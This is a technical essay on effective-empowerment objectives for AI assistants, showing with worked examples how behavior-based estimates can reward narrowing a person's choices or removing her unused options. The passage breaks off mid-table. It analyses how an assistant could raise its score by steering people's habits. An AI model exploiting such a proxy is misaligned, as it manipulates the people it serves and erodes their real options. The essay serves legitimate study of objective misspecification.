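# Whether behavior-based estimates of human empowerment reward narrowing a person's action repertoire

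## Empowerment as a capacity and as a measure of actual behavior

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending signals, and is measured in bits. One bit is the amount someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed empowerment in 2005 as a general motive for animals and robots to keep their options open, other things being equal. Later researchers train an assistant, either a robot or software, to raise the empowerment of the person it works with.

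Empowerment is appealing as an objective because it leaves the choice of goal to the person, so the assistant never has to work out what the person wants. People often do not know their own goals, or change them, or pursue them badly, and an assistant that infers the wrong goal can do real damage by pursuing it. But the assistant still needs a number to raise, and it usually gets that number from a record of how the person behaves. Someone may do few things because few things are possible or because she has settled on what she likes, and a record of behavior does not obviously distinguish the two. This raises the question of whether such an estimate can rise when a person's behavior becomes more stereotyped and, if it can, whether the fault lies in empowerment itself, in the estimate, or in how training uses the estimate.

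### Choices, outcomes and channels

A person and an assistant act in the same environment, one step at a time. At each step, the environment is in some state and each of them chooses an action. The two actions, perhaps along with chance, determine the next state. A policy is the set of probabilities with which one of them picks each action in each state. The person's policy covers her habits and whims as well as her plans. Her repertoire in a state is the set of actions she uses there with appreciable probability.

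Entropy is the average uncertainty of a choice or an outcome. For an action A with probabilities p(a),

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely actions has 2 bits, and an action the person always takes has 0.

Mutual information connects two uncertain things. It is the number of bits that knowing one of them tells about the other. For actions and outcomes there are two equivalent ways to write it, which Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out together:

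I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

Here s is the present situation and S′ is the state that follows. In the version in terms of actions, the mutual information is the drop in an observer's uncertainty about which action the person took once the observer sees the result. The version in terms of outcomes shows that a high value requires outcomes that vary and that depend on the action. A person who flips switches in a house with the power off varies her actions a great deal, but the room stays dark and the mutual information is zero. It is also zero for a person watching a storm, who sees many different outcomes but affects none of them.

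In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) explain channel capacity with a sender and a receiver. The sender puts in a signal, and the receiver gets one that may be different. The channel is the table of probabilities of each received signal for each signal sent. How much information gets through depends on both the channel and how the sender uses it. Someone who always sends the same signal transmits no information, even over a perfect channel. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between sent and received signals over all possible distributions of sent signals, so it depends only on the channel.

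### What an agent could do

Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's actions as the signal sent and its later sensor reading as the signal received. If Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading once the sequence is over, then

empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

The maximum is taken over every probability distribution on action sequences, including distributions the agent would never follow. The agent in this calculation is said to have "free will", meaning that it can pick any sequence, whatever its situation would normally prompt it to do.

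Their companion paper of the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, states explicitly that empowerment measures how much the agent could do in principle, which generally differs from the change it actually makes. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control. If it can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states, it has 1 bit of empowerment.

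The paper's main illustration is an agent on an infinite grid that can stay put or move to any of four neighboring cells, with a sensor that reports its position. Moves are deterministic, so the capacity is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach: log₂ 5 for one step, log₂ 13 for two, and log₂ 61 (about 5.93 bits) for five. An immovable box nearby blocks some paths and lowers the five-step figure to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can both see and push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also control where the box ends up. None of these numbers depends on where the agent chooses to go, so they would be the same if it never moved.

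This quantity is channel-capacity empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls it potential empowerment, and *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a feature of the environment that does not depend on the agent's current policy. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) warns that the distribution that attains the maximum is a device for scoring the situation, not a model of what the human will do.

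### What a person does do

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped the maximum. In their setting the person follows a policy π_H, the assistant follows a policy π_R, and what counts is the mutual information under those two policies as they stand. At time t, in state sₜ, the person takes an action aₜ. A random number of steps then goes by, with each further step happening with probability γ, a number a little below 1. (At γ = 0.9 the wait is ten steps on average.) Call the state at the end of the wait s⁺. Effective empowerment is the expected discounted sum

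ℰ(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ].

Each term is the effective empowerment in one situation, which is how many bits of information the person's current action provides about a future state, given how she and the assistant actually behave. Because the objective sums these terms over a whole interaction, an assistant can increase it by making her present action matter and by steering toward situations in which her later actions will matter.

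Ji and colleagues remark that people sometimes conflate the two quantities, and offer a hiker to keep them apart. At the top of a mountain, with trails leading off in every direction, the hiker has high potential empowerment and can keep it by staying there. Effective empowerment belongs to the hiker who goes down the trails, a different one on different occasions. (Their own definition uses learned skills, meaning whole ways of behaving, as the signal sent, where Myers and colleagues use single actions. The contrast is the same.)

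Researchers switched from computing a capacity to measuring actual behavior mostly because of the data. To compute a capacity, an assistant would need to know what follows from everything the person could do, including the things she never does. Myers and colleagues point out that it has samples only from the current policies, not from more powerful ones. The computation is also hard. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm (1972) finds the capacity efficiently for a small table of actions and outcomes. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why it cannot give an exact answer in large environments, where one has to learn how actions lead to outcomes and find the actions that give the most control, for every reachable situation. The paper's own method uses learned skills to get a lower bound on the capacity. An earlier assistant, which Du and colleagues built in 2020, used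 a rough proxy, the variance of the final states that random behavior leads to. ESR, the assistant of Myers and colleagues, trains a contrastive estimator (one that learns to tell true pairs of action and future state from mismatched pairs) on recorded behavior.

Myers and colleagues also consider the switch an improvement in itself. Effective empowerment credits only what a person does with the situation under her present policy, whereas a capacity credits every state she could reach. Since her policy is presumably useful to her, the assistant should end up helping her reach the states she wants. This is a reasonable hope, but the measure also ignores any option she happens not to use. Their experiments all used simulated people, so it is still unclear whether this trade-off is good for real ones.

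### Four buttons

Suppose a person presses one of four buttons on a panel. Each button always lights a lamp of its own color, and nothing else lights a lamp. Anyone who looks at the lamps knows which button she pressed, so H(A | S′, s) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of her choice.

| How often she presses each button | Mutual information under her policy | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
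| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | about 1.36 bits | 2 bits |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | about 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The figure for the 97 percent case is 0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(100), or about 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits. Most of it comes from the three buttons she rarely presses. The capacity is 2 bits in every case because it depends on the panel's wiring, not on who uses it. Pressing all four buttons equally often attains that capacity.

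The example also shows an error in how Myers and colleagues describe their measure. They state that the mutual information equals the distance between the average future and the furthest future that the person can bring about, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This would make empowerment the size of the set of futures open to her. The description is correct when she uses the buttons evenly, because each lamp is then 2 bits from the average and the mutual information is also 2 bits. When she presses one button 97 percent of the time, each rarely lit lamp is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, from the average, but the mutual information is 0.24 bits. In general, the mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often she takes each action, and it equals the maximum distance only when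 her policy attains the capacity. The size of the set of futures therefore describes the capacity but not effective empowerment, which weights each future by how often she chooses it.

Her behavior can carry as little as 0.24 bits without anything having gone wrong for her. If she wants a red light today, she presses red, and given that goal, her action carries no information. If her goal varies evenly among the four colors from day to day, an observer who does not know the goal sees her press each color equally often and measures 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude more generally that using the whole capacity takes randomness, which people pursuing a goal have good reason to avoid, so unused capacity is not a defect in their behavior. How much goes unused depends on how varied the goals are. The researchers simulated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes,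 drew the goal evenly from the five outcomes, and had the person always take the action most likely to reach it. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and the information carried by behavior averaged 0.497 bits. Ordinary pursuit of goals can therefore come quite close to capacity if the goals vary that much.

### The ceiling on effective empowerment

The panel is a special case of a general bound. In any situation s,

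I(A; S⁺ | s) ≤ H(A | s) and I(A; S⁺ | s) ≤ capacity at s.

Mutual information is H(A | s) minus H(A | S⁺, s), and the entropy of a discrete choice is never negative, so mutual information cannot exceed H(A | s). It also cannot exceed the capacity, because the capacity is its maximum over all policies, including the person's actual policy.

The comparison with capacity must hold the person's later behavior and the assistant's policy fixed and vary only her present choice, because the future state also depends on what she does afterward. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version for whole sequences of actions, in which her later choices may vary too.) The description of the situation must also include whatever affects both her choice and the outcome. For example, if someone takes an umbrella on dark mornings and the model's states leave out the sky, there will be mutual information between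 umbrella and rain even though she has no influence on the weather. Klyubin and colleagues explain that mutual information is symmetric and has no causal direction, whereas capacity presupposes complete control over the signal sent.

Under those conditions, a person who presses the same button every time scores zero, the lowest possible score, and on the four-button panel every shift from even use toward a single habit lowers the score. The simplest form of the worry about narrowing, that doing less always scores more, is therefore false. If anything, the exact measure on such a panel gives a higher score to someone who presses at random than to someone who knows which button she wants.

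But the entropy of a person's choices is only an upper bound on the score. On the panel, the score equals the entropy of her choice because the lamps never fail. When results are noisy, the score is lower than the bound, and the bound does not determine whether the score rises or falls as the repertoire shrinks.

### Three meanings of narrowing

Some of the disagreement about narrowing arises because the word has several meanings. It can mean that the person uses fewer actions or uses them less evenly, that fewer actions are available to her, or that the assistant's model predicts her actions better. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

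When the woman drifts from using the panel's four buttons equally to pressing red 97 percent of the time, her effective empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.24. Her capacity doesn't change, because all four buttons still work and she could go back to the others tomorrow.

If someone presses red and green equally often and never touches blue or yellow, her effective empowerment is 1 bit, although her capacity is 2 bits. If the assistant then removes the blue and yellow buttons, her capacity drops to 1 bit, but she behaves as before and her effective empowerment stays the same. An assistant scored only on effective empowerment would not be penalized for removing the buttons, since the loss would not appear in any record of her behavior. Counting buttons would not be a reliable check either. If the assistant had instead rewired blue and yellow to light the green lamp, she would still have four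 working buttons but only 1 bit of capacity, because capacity depends on how many distinguishable results she can bring about. For this reason, Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating actions with the same effect as a single logical action.

An assistant's predictions can improve without any change in the person or the panel. Suppose that for years she has pressed red 97 percent of the time and each other button 1 percent. A newly installed assistant has no data on her presses and gives every button a probability of one quarter. Its surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the button she pressed) is 2 bits at every press. Some weeks later, its model has the right frequencies and its average surprisal has fallen to about 0.24 bits.

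An estimate of empowerment itself can similarly rise while a person's actions and their results stay the same. One common kind of estimator uses a decoder, a learned model that guesses which action someone took from the outcome that followed. Belikov shows, for an agent's own actions, that such an estimate falls short of the true mutual information by exactly the decoder's average error. If the person at the panel presses all four buttons equally often, a decoder that has learned nothing gives each button a probability of one quarter whichever lamp is lit, and the estimate is 0 bits. Once the decoder has learned the colors, the estimate rises to 2 bits, which was the true value all along. An engineer who watched only the estimate would conclude that the assistant had given this person all her control, even though she had been pressing the same buttons with the same results since the first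 day.

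## When narrower behavior raises the exact measure

If an assistant's estimate is always exactly right, any rise in the score is a rise in effective empowerment itself. Habit always lowers the score on the four-button panel, but the lamps there never fail and nothing the person does later can change which lamp she lit. Without those two features, she can sometimes raise her score by narrowing her behavior.

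### An action with an unreliable result

Suppose a person has three actions. Action A always gives result 1, action B always gives result 2, and action C gives either result with equal chance. If she uses all three equally often, each result comes up half the time, so H(S′ | s) is 1 bit. Once we know her action, the only uncertainty left is the 1 bit that remains when she chooses C. She does that a third of the time, so H(S′ | A, s) is 1/3 bit. The mutual information is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 bit.

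If she gives up C and splits her choices evenly between A and B, the mutual information is 1 bit. If she chooses C a fraction c of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the mutual information is 1 − c bits, so it falls as she uses C more.

Her choices have become less varied, so their entropy has fallen from log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits) to 1 bit. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a paper on writing assistants, uses this entropy as an upper bound on effective empowerment. Here the bound fell even though effective empowerment rose. Belikov explains that, in general, the formula encourages actions with predictable results because it subtracts H(S′ | A, s).

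The effect can be very large. If the person has one action like A, one like B and ninety-eight like C, the measure is 0.02 bits when she uses all hundred equally often and 1 bit when she uses only the first two, each half the time.

Dropping C still raises the score when C is more predictable than a coin toss. Suppose C gives result 1 nine times out of ten, which many people would call reliable. Using A, B and C equally often then scores about 0.79 bits, and dropping C raises the score to 1 bit.

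### Why the best policy can leave actions unused

The channel's capacity is 1 bit throughout, because two results can carry at most 1 bit and choosing A and B equally often reaches that limit. The policy that achieves capacity therefore ignores the third action.

Egger, Bitar and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity-Maximizing Input Symbol Selection for Discrete Memoryless Channels*, prove that removing an input from a channel doesn't reduce its capacity if the input's results are a mixture of the other inputs' results. C is such an input, since choosing it has the same effect as tossing a coin to decide between A and B. They also cite an older theorem that capacity can always be reached with no more inputs than there are possible outputs. With a hundred actions and two distinguishable results, two actions are enough to reach capacity.

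That shows she may leave C unused, but a condition in *Intrinsic Capacity* (2017) shows that she must do so to attain the capacity. The condition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each action's results and her average results. A policy attains the capacity if and only if every action it uses has a divergence equal to the capacity and every action it leaves out has a divergence no larger. When she splits her choices evenly between A and B, each has a divergence of 1 bit. C has a divergence of 0 because its results look exactly like the average, so any policy that uses C falls short of the capacity.

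The same divergences give a rule for policies that are not yet optimal. Write D(a) for the divergence of action a and I for her current score. If she shifts a little probability away from a and spreads it over her other actions in proportion to their present use, the score changes at the rate

(I − D(a)) / (1 − p(a)).

Cutting back on an action raises the score when the action's divergence is below the current score, and lowers it when the divergence is above. C has a divergence of 0 against a score of 2/3, so cutting back on it raises the score. For the person who presses red 97 percent of the time, the rare buttons have divergences of about 6.64 bits against a score of 0.24, so giving them up lowers her score. The panel and the three actions seem to support opposite conclusions about narrowing because the effect depends on how much an observer learns about the result from the action being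 given up, compared with the person's other actions.

When actions have unreliable results, removing some of them can raise the score, but reducing the repertoire to one action cannot. *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e* (2012) proves that a capacity-attaining policy gives every input a probability below 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent), unless the channel has no capacity, in which case every policy is equally good. An assistant that maximized the score for a single choice would therefore leave the person with at least two actions in regular use.

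### Who has to change

Capacity does not depend on how she behaves, so an assistant scored on it gains nothing by changing her habits, whereas one scored on effective empowerment gains 1/3 bit when she gives up C.

The assistant could also gain by changing the world. If it repairs C so that C always gives a third result, using all three actions equally often scores 1.58 bits, and the capacity also rises to 1.58 bits. Both measures reward the repair, but only the behavior-based one also rewards getting the person to stop using the broken action, which may be much easier than fixing it.

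However, an assistant scored on capacity has no reason to keep C available, because removing C does not reduce capacity. This is better than rewarding the assistant for removing C, but it does not protect C.

### Is this just good help?

Dropping C is sometimes what a helpful assistant should encourage. Suppose A and B are reliable switches and C is a loose one that gives each result half the time. The person wants result 1 on half of her days and result 2 on the others, and she uses C a third of the time because she hasn't noticed that it is loose. Once someone tells her, she stops using it. Her score rises from 2/3 of a bit to 1 bit, and the share of days on which she gets the result she wants rises from 83 to 100 percent.

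I think the reply is right about the switch, but it works only because she cares about nothing except which result she gets.

 

A parent decides each evening which of two children picks the bedtime story. She can name the older child (A), name the younger (B) or toss a coin (C), and she does each a third of the time. The toss is fair because she does not control how it lands, which is also why it contributes nothing to the mutual information. If the state records only which child picked, the mutual information is 2/3 bit with the coin and 1 bit without it, the same as for the loose switch. An assistant that persuaded her to stop tossing coins would therefore gain the same 1/3 bit as one that warned her about bad wiring.

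The result changes if the state also records how she decided. An observer can then always tell which of the three actions she took. If she uses them equally often, her score is the full 1.58 bits, and giving up the coin would lower it by 0.58 bits. So whether the coin lowers or raises her score depends on what the designer includes in the state. A designer can include things people are known to care about, but the record also has to last. By the next morning, the household may remember who picked the story but not the coin.

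### A person's later choices as noise

Noise can come from other agents as well as from chance in the environment. Belikov observes that other agents can lower an agent's empowerment by behaving variably, because the agent's own actions then determine less of what happens, and that empowerment can stay high when the others are regular or submissive. Similarly, when a person's own later behavior varies, her earlier choices determine less of what happens.

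Suppose a person on a line takes two steps, each left or right, and the outcome is her final position. Her first step is equally likely to go either way. If her second step is too, independently of the first, she ends two places left, two places right, or back at the start, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The final position has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing her first step reduces this to 1 bit, so the first step carries 0.5 bits of information about it. Her position is known before the second step, so that step alone decides where she ends up and carries 1 bit.

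Now suppose she always repeats her first step. Her first choice then determines both steps, so it carries 1 bit and the second step carries 0.

With a discount factor γ, the independent walker scores 0.5 + γ and the habitual walker scores 1, so the habitual walker scores higher whenever γ is below 0.5. The habit raises the credit for the early choice, which counts in full, and removes credit only from the later choice, which is discounted. This happens even though the moves never fail and the panel's bound still holds for each separate choice.

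Most people are somewhere between these two extremes. If the walker repeats her first step with probability p, her first choice carries exactly p bits and her second carries h(p), the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. Her total is

p + γ h(p),

which is largest when p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−1/γ)).

| Discount factor γ | Independent steps | Always repeating | Best rate of repeating | Score at that rate |
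|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 bits | 1 bit | 67% | 1.58 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.40 bits | 1 bit | 68% | 1.49 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1 bit | 80% | 1.16 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.70 bits | 1 bit | 97% | 1.01 bits |

Some degree of habit scores higher on the exact measure than independent steps at every discount factor in the table, and heavier discounting favors a stronger habit. A perfect habit is never the best, because very rare departures from it add more information than they lose.

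In longer walks, early choices carry less information because more later steps blur their effect. In a walk of six independent steps, the choices carry about 0.14, 0.17, 0.22, 0.31, 0.50 and 1 bit. The most informative choices come last, so they are discounted most. At γ = 0.9, the total is about 1.61 bits, more than the 1 bit for someone who always repeats her first step. At γ = 0.5, it is only 0.38 bits, and the two are equal at a γ of about 0.77. With sixteen steps, independent choices total about 0.99 bits even at γ = 0.9, slightly less than the 1 bit from repeating the first step.

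### Without discounting

When γ = 1, a perfect habit loses in a walk of any length greater than one. The reason is the chain rule for mutual information, which splits the information that a whole sequence of actions carries into one term for each action:

I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s₀) = Σ I(Aₜ; Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, s₀).

Each term is the information one action adds about the walker's final position once the earlier actions are known. In the walk, the earlier steps determine her current position, and what she does next depends only on that position, so these are the same terms that make up her score. Without discounting, they add up to the information her steps together carry about her final position. Since the moves never fail, this equals the entropy of that position. For two steps, it is 1.5 bits with independent choices and 1 bit with the habit. For six steps, it is 2.33 bits with independent choices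 and still 1 bit with the habit.

The undiscounted total therefore rewards a person for ending up in varied places, regardless of which step provides the information. Discounting changes this by giving less weight to information that arrives later. But the chain rule does not remove every reward for habit. If she repeats her first step two thirds of the time, the three final positions become equally likely, and even the undiscounted total rises from 1.5 to 1.58 bits.

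The argument also depends on the state preserving the effects of earlier actions. Belikov gives an example in which an agent makes two binary choices. It sees a 0 after the first choice, whichever option it picks, and at the end it sees whether the two choices differed. Together the choices carry 1 bit of information about the final observation. Measured separately, given only the current observation, each choice carries 0 bits, so the sum is 0. In their theoretical analysis, Myers and colleagues condition each term on the full history of states and human actions, noting that this makes no difference if the state already contains that history.

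### A future state at a random time

The walks simplify the published measure by scoring every choice by the same final position instead of by a state reached after a random wait. With the random wait, the discount factor sets both the weight of later choices and how far ahead the scored state lies, so raising it gives later behavior more time to interfere.

If the walk on the line goes on forever and is scored this way, a person who takes independent steps now scores slightly higher than one who picks a direction once and keeps to it. She scores 1.09 bits against 1 at γ = 0.5, and 1.21 bits against 1 at γ = 0.9. The random wait helps her because it is sometimes only one step long, which makes her latest step easy to see. The advantage that a perfect habit had at low discount factors came from the fixed end point.

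The published measure sometimes rewards a perfect habit. Suppose that a person starts in a hallway between two rooms and at every step chooses which room to be in next. If she picks at random each time, each choice determines only where she is one step later. The state at the end of the wait matches her choice with probability 1 − γ/2. At γ = 0.9, this is 55 percent, and the choice carries about 0.007 bits. Every later choice carries the same amount, and the discounted total is about 0.07 bits. If she instead picks a room once and stays in it forever, her first choice determines every later state. That choice carries 1 bit and her later choices carry none, so the total is 1 bit.

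| Setting | γ | Free choice at every step | One choice, then no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless line | 0.5 | 1.09 bits | 1 bit |
| Endless line | 0.9 | 1.21 bits | 1 bit |
| Two rooms | 0.5 | 0.38 bits | 1 bit |
| Two rooms | 0.9 | 0.07 bits | 1 bit |

On the line, each step starts from where the last one left her, so later steps obscure the effect of an earlier choice but don't erase it. In the house, each choice overwrites the last one. Many everyday choices work this way, such as a television channel, a thermostat setting or a seat at a table. Someone who keeps changing the channel has complete control of the television at every moment but gets almost no credit for it.

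Raising the discount factor to γ = 0.99 lowers the free chooser's total in the two rooms to about 0.007 bits, because it gives more weight to later states, which carry even less trace of what she chose. Myers and colleagues used 0.9 as their standard setting. They also tried an assistant with a discount factor of 0, which took the most empowering action at each step without regard to later ones, and it performed much worse. That is a good reason for an assistant to plan ahead, but in the two rooms free choice scores lower than narrower behavior at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

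Other definitions avoid this effect by changing what counts as the signal or the outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the whole path as the outcome. Because the path includes every room the person entered, each free choice contributes a full bit, however often she changes her mind. Ji and colleagues use skills as the signal, so carrying out a plan over many steps is part of the signal and counts even if the person doesn't choose the plan again at each step.

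### Habit and purpose

One woman goes to her study when she has something to write and to her workshop when she has something to mend, and stays until she finishes. Her neighbor wanders into one room or the other and stays because getting up is an effort. If each person starts in each room half the time and stays there throughout the observation, their actions and results have the same probabilities. Effective empowerment depends only on these probabilities, so both score 1 bit.

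Neither more data nor a better estimator would distinguish the two women, because the estimate is already exact. They differ in why they stay in the study and in what they would do if that reason went away. The first would leave if she finished writing early, but a record in which she never finishes early can't show this.

The formulas of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues distinguish the two cases only because they include the person's goal as a variable. When a person's goal fully determines what she does in each state, as it does for the first woman, all the information in her actions is about her goal. The neighbor's actions carry just as much information, but none of it is about any goal.

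A habit can also hide goals that a person has stopped acting on. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviors, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal. Suppose the neighbor would like to spend some mornings going back and forth between the two rooms but never does. Her score is the same as if she had no such wish, and in the published measure, her score would fall if she began to act on it.

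Commitment can raise the score or lower it. Myers and colleagues write that perhaps the main risk of their approach is that empowerment may conflict with a goal whose pursuit limits a person's other options. Their example is a family that has a child and so can travel to fewer places on vacation, and they do not want an assistant to obstruct such a choice. The example of the two rooms shows the opposite danger, because settling down scores higher there than continuing to choose. The direction depends on how long the effects of a choice last and how later choices alter them, not on whether the person is glad to have settled.

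## Estimators that guess the action from its result

The examples so far assumed that the assistant had exact probabilities. A real assistant has to estimate them from its record of the person's behavior, often by training a decoder to infer each action from its result. A decoder is usually more accurate for actions that are common in its training data. The empowerment estimate can therefore rise when a person gives up actions that the decoder often misidentifies, even if her real influence falls.

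### The variational bound

To calculate the mutual information as H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s), the assistant would need the true probability of each action given each result. *Information Maximization in Noisy Channels* (Barber and Agakov, 2003), also titled *The IM Algorithm*, replaced these probabilities with a model's guesses. The paper is about communication. In one of its examples, a base station receives overlapping signals from several mobile phones and has to work out which bit each user sent.

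For a person's actions, let q(a | s′, s) be the probability that the decoder gives to action a when the result is s′. The estimate is

Î = H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | S′, s)].

The second term is the average logarithm of the probability the decoder gave to the action the person took. The term is 0 if that probability is always 1, and −3 bits if it is always 1/8.

Subtracting the estimate from the true mutual information cancels H(A | s) and leaves

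I − Î = E[log₂ p(A | S′, s)] − E[log₂ q(A | S′, s)],

where p is the true probability of the action given the result. The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, averaged over results. This is the decoder's error. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones. The result is the relation that Belikov gives for an agent's own actions:

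estimate = true mutual information − decoder's error.

This kind of estimate is called a variational bound because it comes from searching a family of models for the one that brings the bound closest to the true mutual information. The bound can still be much too low. Barber and Agakov left a few results out of one of their plots because the bound was negative, although mutual information can't be.

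An upper bound would show how large the shortfall might be. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives one, but calculating it requires the true probability of each result given each action, which an assistant learning from a record does not have.

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) applied the bound to empowerment. Their decoder guesses a whole sequence of actions from the states before and after it. The method needs only samples of what happened, not a model of the environment. They tested it with five-action sequences in mazes of at most 400 states, where they could also calculate the capacity exactly. Using images of the maze, the method found the highest empowerment in the same places as the exact calculation. In a two-room maze, the estimates had a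 correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90, so they tracked the exact values almost perfectly but did not always equal them.

This is good evidence that the bound can work when the learner chooses its own actions and can try each one as often as it needs. But an assistant's decoder has to learn from whatever the person does, and her record may contain a thousand examples of one action and two of another.

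The bound also does not guarantee that the true value rises when the estimate does. If H(A | s) is exact, the estimate equals the true value minus the decoder's error, so an estimate of 2 bits means that the person's actions carry at least 2 bits. But the estimate can rise from 1.5 to 2 bits while the true value falls, as long as the error falls further.

### When the person's policy also has to be learned

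*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out that the bound gives a usable estimate only if the entropy term is known. Mohamed and Rezende could calculate that term because their algorithm chose the distribution of actions. An assistant doesn't choose the person's actions, so it also has to learn a model of her policy.

Suppose this policy model gives probability m(a | s) to action a before anyone sees the result. Its average surprisal is

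−E[log₂ m(A | s)] = H(A | s) + policy model's error,

where the error is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the probabilities of her actual policy and the model's. Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, set out the general form of this equation. If the assistant uses the average surprisal in place of the entropy, its estimate becomes

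Î = E[log₂ q(A | S′, s) − log₂ m(A | s)]

= true mutual information + policy model's error − decoder's error.

For each action, the estimate compares how surprising the action was before the result was known with how surprising it was afterward. A poor policy model makes the person's actions look more surprising beforehand than they should, so the result seems to reveal more about them than it does, whereas a poor decoder makes the result seem to reveal less.

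The estimate is therefore no longer a lower bound, and its bias can have either sign. McAllester and Stratos (2018) state in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that this is true of any estimate built as a difference between two such averages. They recommended the method anyway because, without assumptions about the data, the largest lower bound that any method can guarantee with high confidence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

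Errors that the two models share cancel in the subtraction. Ni and Lotz warn that estimates built from separately trained entropy models are highly biased, so they use one network for both entropies and switch off some of its connections to get the unconditional entropy. An assistant could do the same, though sharing a network does not ensure that the errors will be equal.

Some designers calculate the entropy of the policy model's probabilities instead of the average surprisal of the person's actions under that model. The policy model's contribution to the identity then becomes the model's entropy minus the person's, which can be negative. The two methods agree whenever the model gives every action the same probability, as in the example below.

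An estimator can also use two models, one that predicts the next state from the action and another that predicts it without the action. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, does this for an agent's own actions and remarks that modeling errors may lead the agent to favor states in which its intervention increases uncertainty. That would push the agent toward unfamiliar states, the opposite of a weak decoder's effect.

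### Eight buttons

Suppose the panel has eight buttons instead of four, each with its own lamp. The decoder has learned the colors of four of the lamps. When any other lamp lights, it guesses among all eight buttons with equal probability.

If the person presses all eight buttons equally often, the entropy of her actions is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Half of her presses are of learned buttons, for which the decoder gives the true button a probability of 1, so the log loss is 0 bits. For the other half, the decoder gives the true button a probability of 1/8, so the loss is 3 bits. The average loss is 1.5 bits, so the estimate is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 bits.

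If she then presses only the four learned buttons, equally often, the true value falls to 2 bits. The decoder makes no mistakes, so the estimate rises to 2 bits if the policy model is correct. If the policy model still gives each of the eight buttons a probability of 1/8, every press has a surprisal of 3 bits and the estimate is 3 bits.

| What she presses | Policy model | True value | Policy model's error | Decoder's error | Estimate |
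|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, equally often | Correct | 3 bits | 0 | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| The four learned buttons, equally often | Correct | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| The four learned buttons, equally often | Even over eight | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 3 bits |
| One learned button, always | Even over eight | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| The four other buttons, equally often | Correct | 2 bits | 0 | 3 bits | −1 bit |

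The rise in the estimate comes entirely from the two models. The lamps never fail and each press is scored by its own lamp, so the exact measure falls every time she gives something up.

The fourth row is the most troubling because someone who presses the same button every time gets the same score as someone who uses all four learned buttons, even though her true score is zero. This happens because the out-of-date model assigns every button the same probability. The true mutual information still cannot exceed the entropy of her choice, as noted earlier, but the estimate exceeds that limit.

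The last row shows that using fewer buttons does not always raise the estimate. She has narrowed her repertoire as much as in the second row, but to buttons the decoder hasn't learned, and her score falls from 1.5 bits to −1. The decoder rewards moving toward actions it can already identify. For most people those will be their habits, since habits supply most of the data.

An out-of-date policy model biases the estimate differently. Suppose the decoder has learned every color for the person who pressed red 97 percent of the time on the four-button panel. If she switches to pressing only green while the policy model still gives green 1 percent, her estimate is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, and her true score is zero. If she starts using all four buttons equally often, the estimate is about 4.99 bits and the true score is 2. If she presses only red, the estimate is 0.04 bits. So this error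 rewards a change of habit, whether toward a narrower repertoire or a wider one, but doesn't reward strengthening the habit the policy model has already learned.

### How far narrowing pays

Suppose the policy model is correct and the decoder doesn't change. If the person presses the unlearned buttons a fraction u of the time, and uses the buttons within each group of four equally often, the true value is 2 + h(u) bits and the estimate is 2 + h(u) − 3u bits. As in the walks, h is the entropy of a two-way choice.

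| Share of presses on unlearned buttons | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 bits | 1.50 bits |
| 25% | 2.81 bits | 2.06 bits |
| 11% | 2.50 bits | 2.17 bits |
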